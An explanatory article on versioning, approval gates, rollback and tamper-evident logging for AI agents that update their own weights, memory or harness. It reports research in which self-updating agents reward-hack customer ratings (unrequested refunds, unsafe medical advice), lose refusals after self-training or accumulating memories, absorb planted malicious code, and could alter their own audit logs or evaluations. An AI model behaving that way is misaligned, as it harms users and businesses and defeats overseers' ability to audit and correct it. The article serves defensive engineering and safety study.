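# Versioning, rollback and change approval for AI agents that modify their own weights or memory

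## What is a self-updating agent, and what does change management ask of software?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions. Businesses use agents to write programs, operate websites and answer customers. Many agents change only when their makers release a new version, but others change as they work. They write notes and read them back weeks later, revise their own instructions, or produce records that their operator's software automatically uses to retrain the model. Researchers usually call such agents self-evolving or self-improving. "Self-updating" is a more cautious name, since an update can also make an agent worse.

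Software engineers control change with numbered versions, tests, approvals, gradual release and rollback. They developed these practices for programs that people change, one release at a time. How well the practices suit an agent that changes itself depends a good deal on which part of the agent changes.

### The parts of an agent

The weights are numbers inside the model, set during training, that determine its outputs. The memory store is text or data outside the weights that the agent writes and later reads back. The harness is everything else around the model: prompts, tools, permissions and control code. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven jobs that a harness does, including ending a task, assembling the text that the model receives at each call, and enforcing permissions, and it counts memory as part of the harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern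 Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does much the same but uses the name "scaffold". For change management, it helps to treat memory separately, because a memory store can grow one line at a time during ordinary work.

A self-update is a lasting change to an agent's weights, memory or harness that the agent makes or that follows automatically from its activity. A plan that the agent holds only until a task ends is not a self-update. According to Wei and colleagues, adding lines to a log under fixed rules is not one either. A coding agent that repairs a faulty program has changed itself only if it keeps something from the repair and uses it later.

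Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. Their self-evolving agent must also start some of its learning itself, whereas in ordinary training engineers choose the data and set the schedule. They concede that full autonomy is still an aspiration. The wider definition suits change management better because a nightly retraining job that nobody reviews changes the agent just as much regardless of who started it.

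### One lesson, learned in five places

An online shop might have a customer-service agent that looks up orders, issues refunds and answers customers, who then rate the conversation. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar agent to illustrate misevolution, its term for harmful change that results from an agent's updates to itself, without any attacker. The agent stores past cases with their ratings, associates refunds with good ratings, and begins to offer refunds that nobody asked for.

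That lesson could settle in any part of the agent:

- In the memory store, it is a line of text: customers who got a refund gave five stars.
- In the instructions, the agent adds a sentence to its own prompt about offering a refund early.
- Among the tools, it saves a script that issues a refund in a single call.
- In the control code, it drops a step that compared each refund with the shop's policy.
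- In the weights, the operator's software retrains the model on five-star conversations, and the habit becomes part of the model without appearing as a sentence anywhere.

Shao and colleagues write the agent as θ = (M, mem, T, W), for model, memory, tools and workflow, the last being the order of steps in the control code. While working on a task the agent produces a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₖ), a record of situations and actions in turn. It then receives feedback r, either from outside or from its own critique. An update rule f turns all this into the next version of the agent:

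θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

In the shop, τ is the conversation together with the order lookup and the refund, r is the five stars, and f is the process that turns them into a note or a training run. The rule repeats over a series of tasks, θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), and the designer looks for an f that maximizes total usefulness, Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ). Each version handles the conversations used to produce the next, so an early mistake affects the later evidence. The sum includes only what u measures, so if u is the customer's rating, it leaves out the shop's money.

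In this formula whatever f returns takes effect. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, put a decision in between. The update mechanism only proposes a version c, and then

θᵢ₊₁ = c if the proposal is accepted, and θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ otherwise.

Most change management happens in that gap. The incumbent is the version now in use, the candidate is the proposed version, and a gate is a rule or test that the candidate must pass before it takes effect.

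### How the layers differ

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. A snapshot is a saved copy of the weights, memory and harness, which together determine the agent's behaviour. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator can add to a model and later remove without changing the original weights.

| Part | How often it changes | Can a person read the change? | How to undo it | Whom it affects |
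|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | After any conversation, or during one | Yes, entry by entry | Delete the entry, or restore a saved copy of the store | One user, a group or everyone, depending on who shares the store |
| Instructions | Typically days to weeks | Yes, as edited text | Put the earlier text back | Everyone the agent serves under those instructions |
| Tools and control code | Whenever the agent writes or repairs one | Yes, as code | Restore the earlier code, and check what now relies on the new code | Every task that uses the code |
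| Weights | Hours to months | No; comparing versions takes experiments | Load an earlier checkpoint, or remove the adapter | Everyone who uses that model or adapter |

Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, costly and global, and changes around the model as faster and easier to reverse. Zhou and colleagues argue that the deeper a lesson sits, the more decisions it can influence and the harder it becomes to trace or take back. They find that coding products on the market favour the parts that people can inspect. Weight updates can be fast, however. *Real-time RL for Composer*, from the coding-agent company Cursor, describes a new checkpoint every five hours. Undoing a memory can also take more than deleting a line. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a system that saves the whole memory store at every write so that the agent can return to an earlier state.

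Memory is somewhat riskier than it looks in the table, where it seems the mildest layer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that when an agent forgets everything between tasks, a designer can reason about safety one task at a time, checking that the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That is no longer enough when the agent stores state, because a remembered preference can silently fill in the settings of a tool call, and a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. The paper proposes that every stored item carry its scope, meaning which users and tasks may draw on it, and its provenance, the record of where it came from. In the shop, a note about one customer's delivery address should reach only that customer's conversations, while the refund note, in a shared store, reaches everyone's.

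### What software teams do with a change

Changing software is risky. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google releases new code, reports that new programs and configurations trigger most of the company's incidents. Teams still need bug fixes and security patches, so they pass each change through a series of steps.

Change management starts with versioning. A team numbers each version of a program and keeps the inputs used to build it, so that it can rebuild the same version later. An agent has more of these inputs. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) counts prompts, tools, permissions and the policies about who approves what among them.

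Automated tests come next, and they work best on small changes, where a failure has few possible causes. The average score can mislead, because a candidate that fixes ten cases and breaks eight still shows a modest improvement, even though the agent now fails eight customers it used to serve correctly. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) recommends counting newly failing cases separately from newly passing ones.

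The change then needs approval, usually under the principle of separation of duties, which means that the person who wrote it cannot approve it alone. AWS's *Perform peer review for code changes*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls for approval by at least one other person. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces a security control from the US standards institute NIST, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each change with security and privacy in mind, document the decision and keep the records. However, DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a research programme on software delivery, reports no evidence that formal review by people outside the team is associated with fewer failed changes. It does find that such review slows teams down, and that they then release larger and riskier batches. DORA recommends keeping review by a second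 person but doing it within the team.

Even after a change is approved, the team releases it gradually. In a canary release, the new version handles a small share of real work while the current version handles the rest. In Google's example, a faulty version that fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic produces an overall error rate of 1%. The team compares the two versions on a few measures that users would notice, such as errors and delays. If the new version does clearly worse, the team rolls back, which means returning to an earlier version. *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes rollback as simply sending users back to the old version.

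It is that simple only if the team has a known-good version, meaning an earlier one that it has evidence to trust. Even then, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) points out that restoring a configuration does not reverse what the agent did in the outside world, such as the refunds it paid to the shop's customers.

Throughout, the team keeps an audit log of what changed, when, why and on whose authority. For a self-updating agent, the team has to store the log where the agent cannot alter it.

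ITIL 4, a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, sorts changes into three classes that need different levels of review. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university IT department's guide for its own staff, describes these classes. Standard changes are routine, low-risk and well documented, and are approved in advance. Normal changes are assessed in proportion to their risk, and then a named change authority decides whether to approve them. Peer review or automated tests may be enough for that decision. Emergency changes, such as a patch for a critical security hole, are made quickly and fully reviewed afterwards. In the shop, updating the holiday opening hours would be a standard change, introducing a new refund procedure a normal one, and closing a leak of customer addresses an emergency.

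A change is classed as standard when people have seen many like it and know what it does. An operator whose agent makes hundreds of memory writes a day will want to class them all as standard, but this is risky because the harmful refund note looks exactly like a hundred harmless notes.

### A working case, and the assumptions it keeps

A self-updating agent can operate under change management, like the one described in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026). About once a week, software generates a population of candidate prompts, scores them, then recombines and alters the best. Prompts that violate fixed business rules are discarded before selection. A winning candidate must pass regression checks and a staged rollout, and the previous version stays available for rollback.

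In a two-week trial on live traffic, with users split at random, the share of questions that customers resolved without human help was 9.0 percentage points higher with the new system than with the older, hand-written agent. The new system also differed in other ways, including how it searched the help pages, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from self-updating.

LinkedIn's engineers simplified the problem by not retraining the model and by letting information carry over between sessions only through versioned, evaluated files. This in effect excludes the kinds of self-update that fit release engineering worst. An agent that updates itself in those ways conflicts with four assumptions that ordinary practice rarely has to state.

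Ordinary change management assumes that a person wrote the change and can explain it to a reviewer. A self-update may come only from conversations that nobody selected, and Shao and colleagues list this loss of control over the data among the features that distinguish misevolution. Even changes to the weights no longer require an engineer, since *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports a model that rewrote its own. Zhang responds by moving improvement out of the agent and into an external workflow that produces one release candidate at a time, then promotes or discards it. This restores the review but not the human author, since an AI coding tool wrote the candidates in Zhang's experiments.

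Change management also assumes that releases are separate events, with time to test between writing and release, but a memory write can take effect at the agent's next sentence. Canary releases also give a less reliable comparison, because the candidate and incumbent both keep collecting memories during the trial and drift apart for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Wei and colleagues show that the losses a gate allows at each update add up, so a gate that allows a loss of one percentage point each time can allow a loss of ten points over ten updates.

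Review also depends on being able to read the change. Two checkpoints differ in a great many weights, and explaining a difference in their behaviour can take controlled experiments. Text memories are easier to read, but a reviewer may still not foresee their effects. For example, the entry "Customers who got a refund gave five stars" may be true and look harmless, but three weeks later it could lead the agent to offer an unwarranted refund to a customer asking about a late parcel.

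The last assumption is that the thing being changed has no part in judging the change. Release manuals hardly mention this because it seems so natural, but an agent, unlike a web page, can influence its own test results. Lonkar notes that a candidate may alter the prompt, retrieval rules or output format on which later evidence about it depends, and that each new proposal may already reflect what the evaluator rewarded before. Lonkar would therefore freeze the candidate and test it on fresh cases not used to build it. Wei and colleagues likewise prevent updates from changing the final scoring.

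Those precautions protect the test from the agent, but the test can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the shop's gate measures customer ratings on fresh conversations, with the candidate frozen and the scoring inaccessible to it. The refund habit raises ratings there too, so the candidate passes. Without any tampering, this is still reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way success is measured.

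## What goes wrong when an agent's updates take effect unchecked?

Researchers have produced misevolution in many experiments. Agents that improved at their work also became more willing to carry out harmful requests, took shortcuts at the expense of their users or employers, or filled their memories with mistakes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks, so it shows what can happen better than it shows how often it happens in real use.

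### Training that weakens refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo some of that. Shao and colleagues tested for this in four models that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, attempts them and learns from whether its solutions run correctly. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four models. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell more steeply. One model refused 31.3% of 160 such requests before its self-training and 0.6% afterwards. The same model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so an approval check that measured only skill would have passed it.

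Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps, running HarmBench every 10 steps, and safety drifted downwards over the whole run. The small losses that Wei and colleagues warn about can be too small to measure. If a model loses seven points evenly over 20 checkpoints, each checkpoint gives only one or two more unsafe answers out of 400 than the one before. That is too few to tell from chance, so every candidate passes when compared with the current version. The operator will see the decline only by also comparing candidates with a fixed early version. Even then, no single checkpoint is at fault, so the operator can't just go back to the release before the bad one, as a team would normally expect to, and has to decide how much of the improvement to give up. The test has to stay fixed too. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns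 that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift, because the criterion for choosing updates may itself have changed.

Screening the training data would not have helped here, because the models had trained on ordinary coding problems and Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful among them. When they instead trained one of the starting models directly on the correct solutions, its share of safe answers fell to 52.25%, lower than the 63.5% under the original method. They suspect that the pressure to do well at a task overwrites shallow safety training, though they call this test preliminary. Another model's share of safe answers had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and a short course of safety training afterwards raised it to 62.75%.

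These were small models, and two of the four were base models, which have not had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. There may have been little safe behavior to lose. However, Shao and colleagues saw safety decline in a 70-billion-parameter model that did have such training. They also saw it decline in an agent that operates a computer, whose rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. None of these models is close to the current frontier.

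### Harmless memories that make an agent less careful

An agent's memory can also make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even when its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies that succeeded. They then asked it for malicious code. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent also got better at programming, solving 60% of the software problems instead of 46%.

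Something other than the notes might have caused the damage in that comparison, since the prompt with the notes was also longer and encouraged the agent to learn from earlier successes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, controlled for length. They let agents collect memories from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful tasks. With its memories, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks, up from 37% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 22%, up from 17%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the figures were 38% and 17%, nearly the same as without memories.

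The proposed explanation is that such memories record how to complete a task but rarely when to stop. Each memory was harmless by itself, but an agent became more unsafe as it retrieved more of them at once. Unsafe behaviour rose early and did not fall back, even in runs of 800 steps.

So a reviewer who approves memories one at a time could approve every entry and still have an unsafe agent. The operator has to test the store as a whole, using requests that the agent ought to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tried adding memories of past refusals, which reduced the unsafe actions but made the agent turn down more legitimate work. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself. Its refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and it solved as many software problems as before. Emptying the memory would restore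 the refusals, but the agent would also return to its old level of skill.

Agents can also lose safety instructions when software condenses their notes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that tuning a compression method to keep what the task needs does nothing to preserve a constraint that never comes up until the agent violates it. An operator can avoid this by keeping such constraints outside the text that the software condenses.

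### Shortcuts that earned good ratings

The refund habit in the online shop is reward hacking, and it can occur without a harmful request. Shao and colleagues built 40 test cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a new query and a record of earlier conversations, with success rates for each possible action. In one case, the record showed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for explaining policy, and the customer asked only what the exchange policy was.

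Seven leading models with a memory of past successes chose what had worked before over the interests of the user or the business in over 60% of cases on average. Without the memory, none of them ever did. Results varied widely between models. In one run, GPT-5 failed 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39. Gemini told a user with a gunshot wound to the chest to rest and breathe steadily, explaining that sending people to hospital had very low ratings in its records. An automated judge marked the answers, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model.

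The scenarios are more open to criticism than the marking. The researchers wrote the records by hand, made them more lopsided than a real shop's, and told the agent that success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. A model that fails under those conditions has a real weakness, but the 60% doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would fail in the same way.

A more natural version started with an empty memory and had an agent serve simulated customers for 100 rounds, with a safety test every ten. The agent behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted one customer an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Unlike in a gradual decline, the operator can look for a specific entry and restore a snapshot from before it, provided they have kept both. But the test at round 50 gave no warning, so a clean test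 result goes out of date quickly when an agent keeps writing to its memory.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the 40 cases on eleven newer models in February 2026. They also tried reminding the models to be careful with their memories. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across the four areas for some of the models.

| Model | No memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
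|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| All eleven | 12.5% | 66% | 53% |

The same Shanghai laboratory ran both studies, so this is not an independent replication. Some models now failed sales cases even without memory, which suggests that the conditions had changed somewhat. Still, newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5, while Claude went from 23 failures out of 40 with Sonnet 4 to none with Sonnet 4.5. An operator who changes the model but keeps the existing memory store therefore needs to test the combination again. A perfect score here also does not guarantee safety in other tests, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less safe with memory in Zhao and colleagues' browser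 tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) tested more recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna, as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendars, and medical and financial records filled 89 files. The assistant first did everyday tasks, received feedback, and could update its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched updating off and gave the assistant, and a copy that had never updated itself, new tasks where the assistant's learned habits might do harm. In one example, feedback on an early task led the assistant to adopt a rule that was useful there, and it later disclosed access details that the recipient did not need, while the copy withheld them.

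Self-updating raised task completion in all but one of the comparisons, but in every comparison it also caused safety failures that the twin avoided. The researchers' software searched specifically for cases where the twin stayed safe and the updated agent failed, so the results don't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the answers, including its own. For an operator, the twin may be the most useful part of the design, because comparing the two agents separates the effects of an update from what the model would have done anyway.

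Shortcuts of this kind can settle in weights too, and Cursor has reported reward hacking from its live training.

### Mistakes that multiply

Some updates make an agent less accurate without making it more willing to do harm. Agents often build memory by rewriting their notes into general lessons after each task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this rewriting can produce faulty lessons even from good material. They had GPT-5.4 build lessons from 33 abstract puzzles that it could solve without memory at least once in ten attempts. Its average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes of rewriting.

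Repeated updates can make lessons worse even when the source material is correct. In a related test on 19 puzzles, the model was given the correct solutions at every rewrite. Its accuracy still fell from 100% to about 53% when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote them from all the puzzles at once. Zhang and colleagues observed that the model grouped different problems together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

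Stronger models delayed the decline without escaping it. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models full control of their own memory for 400 steps:

| Model | No memory | Best point | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 performed better at the end than it would have with no memory. An operator who stopped testing any of these agents near its best point would have missed its later decline. Keeping the raw records of past tasks and rewriting them only occasionally worked better in these experiments, and it also lets the operator rebuild the lessons from those records.

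Rewriting is not the only source of trouble, since errors can also spread in a store where the agent only ever adds entries. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, planted false records in such stores and let models answer questions from them, adding each answer as a new record. Let n be the number of records, f the share that are false, and G(f) the probability that the next one is false. Each step then changes f by about

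(G(f) − f) / n

The store gets worse whenever the chance that the agent's next record is false exceeds the share of records that are already false. Models copied false records more readily as they retrieved more of them, so a store that began to get worse tended to keep getting worse, while others improved. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, 3.6% ended in a middle range, where an even spread of outcomes would have put 20.6%. Most of the rest ended with either very few false records or almost nothing else. All 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with almost entirely false records.

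An average error rate can mislead an operator with many agents that each keep their own memory. An average of 40% false entries might mean that most of the agents are fine and the rest are useless. Chen and colleagues found that a fixed number of checks did more good early in a memory store's life than later. A gate that admitted only entries consistent with the existing ones made matters worse, because it protected the false entries, which were in the majority. Labels showing where an entry came from helped only when they correlated with whether the entry was true.

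The exact rates probably do not apply to deployed agents. Most of the questions were about invented worlds, where a model has no knowledge of its own to check the store against. With real facts, models copied falsehoods less often when they knew the subject better. Switching from random retrieval to retrieval by similarity, which most products use, also changed the share of ruined stores by 50 percentage points.

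Errors can also enter a memory without anyone planting them. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) collects studies in which agents stored false lessons because an evaluator was mistaken. It also includes studies in which systems that revise their own harness added safeguards against failures that had never happened.

### What the agent reads

An agent that learns from web pages, other people's code or other agents can take in harmful material and keep it. Sometimes an attacker plants the material, but Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that contamination can also happen by accident. They also cite work linking unauthorised actions to agents' false memories of having permission.

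Shao and colleagues tested the malicious kind by hiding harmful code in copies of popular software projects and asking agents to turn the projects into reusable tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, or 69.0% of the time when told to consider safety first. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test, newer models accepted between 82% and 95% of the altered projects. A safety reminder worked very well for some models, cutting the rate from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made no difference for Seed-OSS-36B. An attacker can do this without access to the agent, by publishing something it will find. Outside code and text therefore need a check before the agent may store them, and a record of where they came from so that the operator can trace them later.

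However, outside text does not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues let agents that could rewrite the file containing their core instructions spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. None of the models became easier to attack, and the success rate against one fell from 53% to 33%. This is probably because security was a popular subject on Moltbook at the time, with 34 of its 100 most popular posts discussing safety.

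Agents can also degrade when they are cut off from outside text. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports on groups of agents that learned only from one another, with no outside correction. They became less truthful and easier to talk into breaking their rules, whether they learned by retraining or through memory. Their resistance to such attacks fell more slowly with memory than with retraining, but their truthfulness fell more sharply, so an operator who tested only resistance or only truthfulness could have misjudged which method was safer.

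## What has to be recorded for each version?

When the shop's operator discovers that the agent has started handing out refunds, they need a copy of the agent from before the behavior began, and a record of what changed so they know which copy to choose. Both must already exist by then, because a self-updating agent overwrites its earlier state as it works.

### What a snapshot contains

To make an old version run again as it did, the operator must save the settings it ran under and the links between its parts, as well as the weights, memory and harness.

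| Part | What to save | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The checkpoint, or the adapter and the exact model it belongs to | An adapter on a different model gives different behaviour |
| Memory store | Every entry, with its scope and provenance | The old agent runs with the new agent's lessons |
| Search index | The index and the model that built it | The agent retrieves different notes from the same store |
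| Instructions | The full prompt, including text that the harness adds | The agent follows rules that the old version never had |
| Tools | Definitions, code and the versions of outside services | An old instruction calls a tool that now works differently |
| Permissions | What each tool may do, and what needs approval | The old agent gains powers granted later |
| Runtime settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, serving software, hardware | The same weights give different answers |
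| Links | The version of every part above | Nobody can tell which parts ran together |

The record should also include the search index, which is easy to forget. Many agents find memories by similarity. A small separate model turns each note into a list of numbers, and software returns the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the current question. If the operator restores the notes but rebuilds the index with a newer model, the agent may read different notes before answering than the original version did.

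A vendor's version number may cover less than the table does. Anthropic's *Define your agent*, the documentation for a service that runs agents on Claude models, describes a version as a bundle of the model, prompt, tools and permissions. The number goes up when any of these changes. But the operator can override the prompt or model for a single session without creating a new version, and attaches memory stores separately, so two conversations under the same version can have different instructions and memories. If the operator switches models and leaves the reasoning effort blank, the service also fills in the new model's default. The operator should record the values in force for each session as well as the version number.

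If a saved version only points to its parts, deleting one of them can make rollback impossible. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company that hosts agents, says in its documentation that customers can return to an earlier version only while all of its knowledge bases (the collections of documents that the agent searches), guardrails, and connections to functions and other agents still exist. An operator can avoid this problem by copying the parts into the snapshot or by blocking the deletion of anything that a saved version still uses. DigitalOcean also gives the restored version a new identifier, so the operator's log has to link it to the version it came from.

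The parts must also come from the same moment, or a snapshot might pair this morning's refund script with last night's notes. *Planarian* (2026) presents a system that saves the files on the agent's machine together with remote state, such as a database, at a point between two tool calls. Restoring them does not rewind the conversation, which still includes the agent's failed attempts. That can be useful, but an operator who wants exactly the old behaviour has to restore the conversation too, or start a new one.

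Operators who rent a model over the internet can't save its weights. They can record the model's exact name, but they can run that version only while the vendor keeps serving it.

### How much space the copies take

Text memories are small enough to copy often, as *ChronoMem* does. Weights are another matter. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5, Cursor's coding model, has 1.04 trillion parameters, or individual weights. Together with the five-hour cycle that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe for an earlier Composer model, that figure gives an illustration of the cost, assuming one byte per parameter and a copy of every checkpoint:

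- One checkpoint: 1.04 trillion × 1 byte = 1.04 terabytes
- Checkpoints per day: 24 ÷ 5 = 4.8
- Storage per day: 4.8 × 1.04 ≈ 5 terabytes, or about 1.8 petabytes a year

The figures double at two bytes per parameter, which is also common. A team that wants to resume training from a checkpoint must also save the training algorithm's internal state.

Storing only the differences between versions takes much less space than storing full copies. Fireworks AI, which sells model hosting and training, reports in *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* that neighbouring checkpoints of a 1,024-gibibyte model differ by an average of 20.3 gibibytes, or 1.98%. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the small differences to rounding. The models they studied store each weight with only eight significant binary digits, so most training adjustments are too small to change the stored value.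 In six models, 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed at each training step.

If the operator in the illustration kept one full copy a week and stored the other checkpoints as differences of 1.98%, a week's checkpoints would take up about 1.7 terabytes instead of 35. The real saving could be smaller, because both measurements compare neighbouring training steps, and five hours of training may include many steps.

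The differences have to be exact. If software subtracts an old weight from a new one and later adds the result back, rounding can produce a slightly different number, and the error carries into every later version. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by recording which bits changed. If a stored value ends in the bits 01 and the new value ends in 10, the difference is 11, which means both bits flip. Flipping them again restores the old value, so an operator could use the same differences to return to an earlier version or move to a later one.

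A difference works only with the version it was computed from, so one damaged or missing difference makes every later version unrecoverable, up to the next full copy. Fireworks AI publishes full copies at intervals for its training system and uses checksums (short codes computed from the data) to confirm that each rebuilt checkpoint is correct.

Adapters are small from the start. An 8,192 by 8,192 block of weights holds 67,108,864 numbers, and a full table of changes to it would hold just as many. A rank-16 adapter instead stores two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, whose product is added to the original block. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. At that ratio, each save of the trillion-parameter model would take about 4 gigabytes. The operator must still keep the original model, because the adapter is useless without it.

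Operators can also thin out old copies. If an operator keeps every checkpoint for two days, then one a day for the rest of the month, and then one a month for the rest of the year, that makes about 49 full copies, or 51 terabytes, instead of the 1,752 copies in a full year. The closely spaced recent copies help after a sudden failure, and comparisons with the older ones reveal slow decline. The operator should keep known-good versions, versions under investigation, and any copy that later differences depend on, regardless of age.

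Memory services also have retention limits. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that saves an unchangeable version at every write but may delete old versions after 30 days, although it always keeps recent versions of notes still in use. An operator who finds out after six weeks that the agent has been rewriting a correct note may have lost the correct text, unless they exported it. No single command restores an old version, so the operator has to fetch it and write its content back to the note.

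### What goes into the audit log

The audit log has an entry for every change. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends giving each version a number, a description of the change, an author and a reference to its test results. It asks teams to version permissions and decision thresholds as well as prompts. For a self-updating agent, "author" is too vague, because the log should separate whatever proposed the change from whoever allowed it. An entry for the shop's refund note might look like this:

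| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 |
| Change | Added note 812 to the shared memory store |
| State before and after | Hashes of the store |
| Proposed by | Agent version 7, in conversation 5530 |
| Reason | Customer gave five stars after a refund |
| Authority | Standing rule for routine notes, no human review |
| Tests | None |
| Way back | Snapshot taken at 10:40 |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the operator can use the two hashes in the entry to check whether a saved store is the right one.

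Software should fill in these fields from what it can observe wherever possible, because an agent's own account may be wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes 437 records of training experiments, with the hardware and software versions read directly from the machines. Even direct readings have limits, since one graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory returned the name of the model the researchers had specified.

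If the agent could edit or delete past log entries, it could remove the evidence that reviewers need to judge its next update. It might do this without intending to deceive, for example if asked to tidy up old files or shorten long ones. An attacker who takes over the agent would have the same access. It is safer for a separate service with its own credentials to write the log.

Someone with access to that service could still alter the log, so engineers link its entries in a hash chain. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the software computes the hash of each entry from its number, its content and the previous entry's hash:

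hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, contentᵢ)

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Here is a chain of three entries, with short invented hashes in place of the real ones, which are much longer:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposed note 812 | 0000 | 4b7e |
| 2 | Standing rule admitted the note, no human review | 4b7e | 91c0 |
| 3 | Agent used the note in conversation 5571 | 91c0 | d26a |

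Suppose an employee later edits entry 2 to read that a manager reviewed the note. Its content now hashes to 3f58, which doesn't match the recorded hash, 91c0. If the employee also replaces the recorded hash with 3f58, the check fails at entry 3, which still contains 91c0 as the previous hash.

A forger could recompute entry 3 as well, giving it the hash a917, and the whole chain would then pass. The forgery shows only if someone has kept a copy of the original last hash, d26a, where the forger can't reach it. That copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the last entry. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets operators store the latest hash in an outside system that accepts additions but no edits.

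A hash chain protects only the events that were recorded in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly does not guarantee completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers left out or invented 28 events. A hash chain over the harness's own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. An operator can get closer to a complete log by allowing changes to the memory store only through the service that writes the log entries.

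### Signatures and the origin of an update

The operator must also be sure that the checkpoint they load is the one that passed the tests. A team can sign a model file by computing its hash and signing that hash with a private key, which is a secret number. Before loading the file, the serving software checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if it has changed. Software developers already sign programs this way. *NovaFabric* (2026) extends the practice to complete records of agent sessions and adds a trusted timestamp.

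A signature shows who approved a file only if the right party holds the signing key. If the retraining software holds the key, a valid signature shows only that the software produced the file. Keeping the key at the approval gate is more useful, because a signature can then show that the candidate version passed.

A single note is fairly easy to trace to its origin, because the log can record the conversation in which the agent wrote it. Anthropic's memory service automatically links each of the agent's writes to a session. When an agent condenses many notes into one lesson, the lesson's log entry should list all of those notes so that the operator can find every lesson based on a bad one.

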